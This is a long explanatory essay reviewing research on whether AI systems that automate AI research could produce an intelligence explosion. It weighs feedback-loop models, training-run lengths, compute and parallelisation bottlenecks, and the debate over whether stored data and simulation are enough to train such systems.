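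Progress could also speed up only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes the first 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls by almost half. Even if the first process then needed no compute at all, the total could not fall by more than half, because the second would need as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts, and expect them because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others.

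Progress could also be too narrow to lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities needed to improve algorithms from those useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the first kind. An AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research, where computers can quickly measure many results, while improving much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. Salvaggio criticised Good's argument for the same weakness.

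Other feedback loops could add to the one in software. More capable AI earns companies more money to spend on chips and data, and it may help design the chips too. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two fellow economists describe how capable AI could speed up the development of other technologies and the production of goods and services. Their research paper on the subject examines many such loops at once.

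Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain an acceleration together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software progress 0.6% faster and hardware progress 0.5% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware progress 0.6% faster and software progress 0.5% faster. If both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, so their growth rates rise. If only software improved, its progress would become just 0.6% faster and its growth rate would fall. With more loops, the acceleration sustains itself if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which is 1.1 in this example, is greater than 1.

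Chan and colleagues report that the economists concluded that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But new chips and factories usually take years, so hardware improvements would take effect much more slowly than software improvements.

### The case for fading gains

Some researchers doubt that any of these models captures how AI development works. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models, agrees in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that AI is becoming central to its own development. But he thinks friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement, and he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

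Part of Lambert's argument is that building a leading model is becoming more complicated. He cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called a "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence. He also cites a study that found a long decline in patents per person, though this tells us little about AI research. Chan and colleagues offer better evidence from other fields, noting that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

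However, r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Ho and Whitfill estimated r above 1 using data from a period when researchers were already using up the easy ideas. So Lambert can't count this difficulty again as a reason for progress to fade. He would have to show that ideas will get harder to find at a faster rate than before. That could happen, especially if growing compute supplied many of the earlier ideas.

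Lambert also thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run hundreds of experiments to improve one score, but a good researcher has to combine many methods without making the model worse at something else. He says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, but AutoML never changed his own work.

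The comparison with AutoML is weak because today's agents do far more, including finding faults and designing experiments. His point about judgement is stronger. Models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session, but they still do badly when the result can't be scored automatically.

The third friction is coordination. Lambert says one person might give useful tasks to three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, if 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, even unlimited workers can't finish it more than 20 times as fast. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. Goel and colleagues found that even different models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more accurate, so mixing models may not help much.

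Here, too, the standard model already includes some friction, since a low λ means extra researchers duplicate each other's work. But the estimates of λ come from human researchers, who differ from one another more than copies of a model do. For millions of AI researchers, λ could be much lower than 1.40. Making AI researchers more capable, and not just more numerous, would avoid part of this problem.

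Lambert also points out that people will keep deciding who gets money and compute, though he considers this a smaller obstacle. More importantly, he doubts that AI will find new approaches as significant as the reasoning models that followed earlier chatbots. If each approach eventually stops yielding improvements, progress could slow until someone finds the next one.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before is evidence against Lambert's view, but it isn't decisive. He had predicted a large step forward in 2026, and a curve that later flattens can look exponential at first. A few more years at the higher pace would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

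Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on how people measure it. Ord uses the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 200 points a year roughly triples its odds of beating a fixed opponent each year. Calling progress "more linear than exponential" therefore means little without specifying the scale.

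Progress can become very fast without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before. The frictions Lambert describes could prevent endless acceleration and still allow this tenfold speedup.

### Where a chain could stop

Even if r is well above 1, we can't tell from it how far a chain of successors could go. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later.

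He lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't reliably win a game whose rules favoured its opponent.
- Energy and matter are limited. Our solar system has one star, and reaching others would take a very long time.
- Silicon chips may have a best possible design that is still far below what physics allows.
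- Neural networks may be unable to make full use of the available compute, even with the best possible training.
- Training data may lack information that a system needs, such as skills people can't put into words.
- The first system in the chain may have weaknesses that stop its successors from getting as far as any of the other limits.

The first two ceilings probably lie far above human ability, so a chain that reached them would already have produced superintelligence. The other four could lie lower. For example, a chain might find the best way to train neural networks on existing data and still need a different kind of AI to match people at learning from a few examples. The small self-training systems that declined after three rounds may have hit Ord's last ceiling, since larger models often kept improving for longer.

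Some measures could hide such a ceiling. A system that gets 99% of a certain kind of task right makes one mistake in every 100 tasks. At 99.9%, it makes one in every 1,000, and at 100% the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. A graph of that number would rise steeply, even though the system had only become perfectly reliable at a limited set of tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Even an infinite horizon would not show how well a system learns new skills or handles work unlike the tests.

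More research on algorithms may help least when progress is limited by a lack of data, because even the best method can't learn from evidence nobody has collected.

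## How much do training runs and computer experiments limit the pace?

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of AI software quality takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. The calculation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one, but many improvements help only after a developer has trained a new model with them. Developers also have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and these take compute and time.

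### Why the length of a generation matters

Ord asks how short the generation time, from one system in the chain to the next, would have to become for ability to grow without limit before some definite date. Call the length of the first generation T₁, the second T₂ and so on, and call the gains in ability that they bring ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on. Ord proves that this runaway growth happens if and only if

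- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the times add up to four years, infinitely many generations fit into that period, and gains that grow without limit pass every level before it ends.

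Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and infinitely many more doublings would have to happen within the next day and a half.

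Even if generations keep getting shorter, ability may not become infinite by any date. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows slowly but without limit, passing ten years after more than 12,000 generations. Ability then stays finite at every date, however large each gain is. Solomonoff's series has a finite total, so adding the same small gain each generation would make ability infinite by a fixed date.

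The standard model of research reaches infinity in about 19 months because it treats improvement as continuous, as if the generation time were zero. Ord's theorem shows that the acceleration would end if the generation time couldn't fall any further, even if ideas never became harder to find.

### When generations can't get any shorter

Suppose that the research for a new system takes five months and its training run takes one. Each system halves the research time for the next, but the training run always takes a month. The research for ten generations takes

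5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … ≈ 10 months

and the ten training runs take another 10. Ten generations therefore take about 20 months, compared with 60 at the original pace. By the tenth generation the research takes only about seven hours, and the pace has settled at one generation a month.

That could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubles ability, ability grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and even a 10% gain per generation roughly triples it. The hundredfold improvement in Chalmers's example, which needs 49 generations at 10% each, would take about five years instead of nearly 25. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, progress would be faster than exponential even if every generation took the same time.

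Ord thinks progress in an intelligence explosion might accelerate while AI shortens the time between AI generations from human to machine timescales, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling on ability.

The minimum time needed to produce a successor depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the current chip-printing technology takes decades, designing better pre-training takes months, and designing a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) takes seconds. But he expects that an agent rewriting its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. A long chain of successors therefore probably needs at least some new training in each generation.

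### How long training runs take

The research group Epoch AI estimated in July 2025, from data on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had explained in *The longest training run* that the length of runs is limited because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods, and so overtake one that started too early. They put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

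A short calculation shows where the newer figure comes from. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to settle on its chips and methods when training begins. An earlier start allows more training, but with worse chips and methods. If these improve together by a factor of e^g a year, a run of L years achieves an amount of training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the money. This makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

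If AI made methods improve ten times as fast, the best length for a training run under the same formula would be about a month. Developers would then have a reason to shorten their runs, because a model that took nine months to train would be badly out of date when it was finished.

Developers can also improve a model without repeating the whole training run. Post-training for K2-Horizon took only about 13 days, and developers can put the same base model through several rounds of post-training or give it better tools. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much such methods can improve a model. Guo and colleagues thought that much of DeepSeek-R1's potential came from pre-training, which suggests one limit.

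A developer who learns to train twice as efficiently can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates how much using some of these gains to shorten training would delay the acceleration. He assumes that if training took no time, software quality would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. But to make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

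Requiring one extra doubling of software quality slows a steeper acceleration more. Chan and colleagues' numbers imply that the pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings, so one more raises the number needed by nearly 40%.

The delay is also much longer if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Davidson simulated this case, starting with methods improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before ability becomes infinite in his simulations.

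| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process 2 to 3.5 times as long but doesn't stop it. These simulations don't include a minimum training time. If they did, Ord's theorem would rule out the infinite ending, but many months of rapid progress could still come first. Davidson also assumes that developers can always turn a saving in compute into a shorter run, which is only possible if enough of the computation can happen in parallel.

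### Can researchers replace compute?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments make up most of the cost of developing a model. Running AI systems that do research also takes compute, which Cunningham and colleagues count as a separate possible bottleneck. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between AI systems that think of ideas and experiments that test those ideas.

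How much a shortage of compute slows progress depends on whether researchers can make up for it. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas and enough compute to test 100 of them a month. If extra researchers can pick out the weak ideas beforehand, the company makes more discoveries with the same computers, so researchers are a substitute for compute. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, extra researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Researchers and compute are then complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

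Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 2 it uses four times as much, and with σ = 0 it doesn't change the mix. When σ is below 1, the amount of compute limits progress even if the number of researchers is unlimited.

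In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how high this ceiling would be if labour and compute started out equally important. One estimate for workers and equipment in American manufacturing is σ = 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI researchers could make progress only five or six times as fast as today. With σ = 0.83, the ceiling would be 32 times today's pace.

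Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible because abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the process more efficient. Factories have few comparable options. He also notes that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed only about twofold, while AI might multiply research labour by a thousand or more.

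His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and he expects a shortage of compute to matter little until late in an intelligence explosion. But by his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 32 times as fast if σ were 1, and only about 10 times as fast if it were 0.83, so a company could notice the shortage quite early.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

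Two models gave opposite answers about whether compute can substitute for researchers. In one, the inputs to research are researchers and raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

The other model counts only experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive even though compute got cheaper, because the largest runs grew so quickly. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu consider an intelligence explosion without extra hardware implausible in that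 case, whereas with σ above 1 it would depend on the returns to research effort.

Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. When they changed how they calculated compute prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, although the margin of error includes 1. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

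Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments aren't essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Yet AI methods kept improving, which is good evidence that other things can make up for missing large experiments. However, Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of that progress may have depended on the growth in compute.

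A company that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of full-sized runs can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough, because they reduce the compute needed for small experiments and full-sized runs by the same proportion.

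### Do small experiments predict large ones?

The result of a single small experiment can reverse at a larger scale. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), adding genre information made a program's film recommendations worse when the researchers trained it on a small part of the data, but better when they used all of it. The researchers suggest running several small experiments of different sizes and extending the trend. The K2 Team did something similar when it chose its training data.

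The value of an improvement can change with model size, even if it works at every size. Researchers often measure this value by the compute multiplier, the compute the old method needs to reach a certain level of performance divided by the compute the new one needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The multiplier was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. A company that had tested the transformer only on small models would have greatly underestimated its value. The design changes in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also bring larger savings as models grow.

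Other improvements shrink as models grow. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Newer optimizers sped up training by a factor of about 1.4 compared with the standard one for models with 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. Part of the difference may come from the settings the researchers chose for the standard optimizer, because those settings alone can shift the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3.

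Some optimizers keep a stable advantage as models grow, as the one in *ARO* (2026) did. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes consistent gains to adjusting the settings properly for each model size, but warns that its adjustment rule may fail for even larger models.

Poorly chosen settings may be why many small experiments fail. A 2020 study concluded that, as language models grow, their number of weights should increase much faster than their training data. Developers followed it and trained their models on too little text, until a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that affect small models most, including how researchers tuned the settings.

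Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning matters when small models are used to predict the performance of larger ones. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights, looked for a trend in performance, and checked it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable trend. A trend appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

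Small models need careful tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. A quick comparison of two designs in small models may therefore mainly reflect which one happened to get better settings.

This is encouraging for automated research. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, and AI agents could run hundreds of such tests. Lourie and colleagues used carefully tuned small models to answer a question about the transformer's design that had taken the field years to settle.

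But their largest test model was about 1,400 times smaller than K2-Horizon. They also found that small errors compound when researchers extend a trend to larger models, and they expect experiments on training data to need different techniques. Small experiments can replace some large ones, but nobody has yet shown that experiments can keep getting smaller relative to the full-size model as AI researchers improve.

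### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with plenty of compute, some research steps have to wait for others. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. Yet the standard model of research allows enough engineers to do this, because it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor.

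*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on how many researchers can do useful work at once. The limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work and for sharing and combining results. If a company's tools can coordinate at most a million AI researchers, running 20 million brings no more progress than running one million until the tools improve.

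Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly the limit rises. If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology under study improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

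Experiments limit the pace partly because some of their computations have to happen in order. In a training run, each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten this sequence. A company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

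Coordination also limits how many AI researchers can usefully work together, partly because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies have large advantages over people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, and developers may learn to make them more varied. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited jump in the number of researchers who can work together when AI takes over research.

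He doesn't claim that this limit will prevent or even delay an explosion, because researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show the limit for current tools. Repeating the test with better tools would indicate how quickly that limit can rise.

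## Can an AI learn enough from stored data and simulation?

A company's AI researchers can't calculate a fact that none of their data bears on, no matter how much compute they have or how well they work together. How fast AI systems can produce better successors therefore also depends on how much a very capable system could work out from existing data and from simulations it builds. People have argued about this since at least 2008, at first in general terms and more recently about how developers train actual models.

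### Thought without experiments

*Thinkism*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is named after the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. Kelly doubts that any intelligence could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research, because the research doesn't contain the necessary data. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects people to simulate whole cells one day, much faster than real cells grow, but they would still have to check the simulations against real cells, which would grow no faster than before. One of Kelly's later objections to predictions of superintelligence is that intelligence is only one factor in progress (Kelly, 2017).

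The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that people gain knowledge by "formulating explanations and testing them against reality", and that running an algorithm faster doesn't replace the tests. He thinks forecasts of superintelligence confuse an intelligent machine with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one field at a time, at the pace of events.

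Thousands of copies of an AI could study thousands of fields at once, so "one field at a time" describes a person better than an AI. The copies would still have to wait for events in each field. Kelly's examples also concern what a superintelligence could discover, not whether AI systems could build one. He thinks a machine smarter than people is probably possible and would speed up science.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, goes further. In a 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend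 a similar view. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, because an agent's performance generally changes when its context does. If Chollet is right, AI systems training their successors inside a data centre would stall unless their surroundings became richer too.

### How much can a strong reasoner deduce?

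Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that an AI needs some experience to learn a new task. But he argues that "some" doesn't mean "a lot", and that an AI might master an octopus's body in three days.

One of his examples is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

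(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that a coin lands heads at 1/2 before any flips and at 5/6 after four heads in a row. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate will be close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips. The same rule works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, so a general method can become good at a particular problem with modest experience. Chollet had cited a theorem that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and that we don't live in one of those worlds.

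But a cell or a company has an enormous number of unknowns, while a coin has only one. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero's rapid mastery of Go, but nobody can simulate a cell or a company as exactly as a board game.

Yudkowsky had made the same case in a short story in 2008. The stars begin to flicker in a code, which over six weeks transmits a picture of about four million bits to humanity. More pictures follow, ten years apart, and by the third, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world. In this allegory, humanity stands for an AI and the slow-moving senders stand for us. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

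How much data a superintelligence could save depends on how efficiently human scientists already use theirs. Suppose there are a billion equally likely explanations of something, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. On average, an answer can rule out at most half of the remaining explanations, so even a perfect reasoner typically needs about 30 observations. Someone who rules out a quarter each time needs about 72, and someone who rules out one in a thousand needs more than 20,000. If human scientists are closer to one in a thousand, a superintelligence could manage with several hundred times less data than they use. If they are closer to a quarter, it would save little more than half. Nobody knows which is closer, and the answer probably differs between fields.

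A better reasoner can also choose observations that rule out more theories. But an observation that would look the same under two theories can't show which is right. For a falling apple, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. The perfect reasoner could think of general relativity after three frames, but it couldn't know that the theory was true. In Yudkowsky's story, too, two rival theories fit the first picture, and people can't choose between them until the second arrives.

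A system can deduce whatever follows from rules it already knows, as AlphaGo Zero did. In principle this includes a protein's shape, which follows from its chemical sequence and the laws of physics. But the systems that now predict these shapes learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. A system has to observe whatever the rules leave open, such as which of many workable chemical pathways evolved in a cell. Kelly is right that such questions require observation, but he gives no reason to think they must require many observations.

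### Why current models need so much data

Today's models are far from perfect reasoners. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares the sample efficiency of models and people, meaning how much they learn from a given amount of data. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered around 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as much.

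Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates that size alone can't close this gap. According to a formula from 2022, a model's prediction error is the sum of a fixed minimum, a part that shrinks as the model grows, and a part that shrinks as its data grow. When a developer divides compute well between size and data, the two shrinking parts are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first of them, so the second could double without making the model worse overall. Since the second part falls roughly as the amount of data to the power −0.3, the developer could then use

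2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10

times less data. A gap of up to a million would barely change.

The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that such comparisons match a person who already knows a lot against a network that starts with no knowledge. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. People finished the original in under two minutes, but took over twenty when the main visual cues were hidden, and many resorted to memorising moves. Much of their apparent skill at learning games had come from prior knowledge. Trained language models also learn quickly when they have relevant knowledge, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

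Prior knowledge explains only part of the gap. Patel points out that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a leading model's weights, so people can't have inherited most of what they know. He also observes that models still seem to need the work of hundreds of experts for each additional skill, even after training on most of what people have written. An educated person can learn a skill such as a programming language with far fewer teachers.

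Developers can get more out of stored data by using more compute on it. In work by Yang and colleagues (2025), which the same LessWrong essay describes, a model learned to write a new document from a related one and then added such documents to its own training data. The added documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have produced.

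Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) is a more striking case. It learned to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside its own predictions. It became the first AI to obtain diamonds without having played the actual game first, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row. It also did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. This shows that an AI can learn a complicated skill from stored data and a simulation it has built itself. However, the recordings showed people playing the same game it had to learn, with notes on when they had achieved something, and no such recordings exist for many kinds of work.

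### Reed's case for practice in the world

The lack of recordings is central to an argument by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence would soon follow. His reasoning has five steps:

1. An AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies don't have the data for this practice, because nobody recorded how people carry out most tasks.
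3. Better sample efficiency can't help where there is nothing to learn from.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap, because an AI can't judge success at work it doesn't yet understand, and because some of the data exist only once people have reacted to what it does.
5. The missing data will therefore arrive only as fast as people put AI to work in the world.

The second step depends on the difference between a record of a task being done and writing about the task. Programmers leave behind their finished code, while negotiators and company founders leave behind memoirs and advice. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, for which Claude can write persuasive advice but which it doesn't play very well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of on games.

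For the fourth step, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want through what they buy. Their response to a new product isn't stored anywhere until someone offers it to them, so no simulator can look it up. Reed illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players ruin it within minutes.

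The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A chain of successors cut off from the world would keep improving on its own tests, and people might mistake it for a superintelligence until they used it.

The second and third steps don't fully support Reed's conclusion, because some relevant data usually exists already. Medical students learn a great deal from textbooks before they see a patient, and hospitals, courts and companies keep detailed records of real cases. A computer can also generate endless games of Dominion, because the rules are known. Claude's weakness at the game therefore shows what its developer hasn't trained it to do, and may be a poor guide to what training could achieve.

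His point about markets is harder to answer, but even the best entrepreneurs can't know beforehand how customers will respond. A superintelligence would only have to do much better than they do, perhaps by learning more from each response. Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could give it that ability. He thinks they lack the varied set of real problems they would need to tell which of two learning methods is better.

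### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson agrees that trained networks often do badly at tasks unlike those in their training. But he thinks the methods that produce those networks carry over to new tasks much better. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train networks to play either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to do string theory.

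Davidson expects AI researchers in a data centre to find a learning method that could pick up a job like running a hospital from about as much experience as a person needs, rather than to create a system that already knows how to do it. They could improve the training algorithms, help models learn from material they read while working, have them generate extra practice from a few real examples, or look for something entirely different. Gathering the real examples might then be quick. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would capture over 300 years of experience per occupation. Firms might refuse to share such data, but he guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

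His three examples don't support him equally well. AlphaZero's method transferred between games, but all of them have exact rules and clear winners. The transformer worked on very different kinds of data, though it needed huge amounts of each, so it was general but not sample-efficient. Human learning is both general and efficient, which proves that such a method is possible. But evolution developed it through animals living in the real world, so it isn't evidence that anyone could find such a method in a data centre.

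Davidson answers that developers have advantages that evolution lacked. Evolution did not select for the ability to do accountancy, while a company can measure how well a training method transfers and keep changing it until it transfers well. The company can also include a few real tasks in the training.

Davidson expects shortages of data to slow things down. AI systems learned today's research methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If they invent a better method, no such material will exist for it, and they may be worse at using it than the old one. Data quality will also become harder to improve once it passes the level of the best human experts, because people will no longer be able to provide better examples. Davidson thinks these two problems would at most double the length of the intelligence explosion. In his illustration, one stage takes four months and the next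 takes one. If both take 50% longer, they last six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates.

That conclusion depends on the delay being about the same at every stage. If each new method were stranger than the last and took proportionally longer to learn, the acceleration could disappear. One reader of the essay suggested that good judgement about research may itself require learning quickly from a few results. In that case, AI might need human-level sample efficiency before it could start an explosion, rather than gaining it during one. Davidson would answer that people can keep doing the parts of research with little data until AI catches up. He also grants that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI first automates AI research.

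Reed told Transformer that he expects long delays in AI research too. That research includes running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them, and much of the knowledge required is in the heads of the people who do it. He suspects that if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, gathering enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and such setbacks would add up to years.

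Davidson is right only if digital tasks are varied enough that a method can't succeed on all of them by relying on something they share, such as quick feedback or easy repetition. Reed has to assume that AI researchers couldn't recognise a good general learning method without using it extensively in the real world, even if they could test it on many digital tasks and a few real-world ones.

### Does practice at code and mathematics carry over?

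If reinforcement learning on code and mathematics made models much better at everything else, Reed's first step would fail, and a chain could become superintelligent by practising only what computers can check. So far the evidence favours Reed. He writes that companies had used this kind of training heavily for over a year without showing convincingly that it generalises, and Davidson also calls its generalisation "fairly limited". METR found that models couldn't design a useful test of AI systems, even though their programming ability was growing rapidly.

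Job advertisements also give some evidence that practice at programming doesn't teach an AI other office skills. Patel describes advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write market research, all as training material. If programming practice taught these skills, companies would have less reason to pay for training material for each one separately. They might still pay for it because it is faster, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test.

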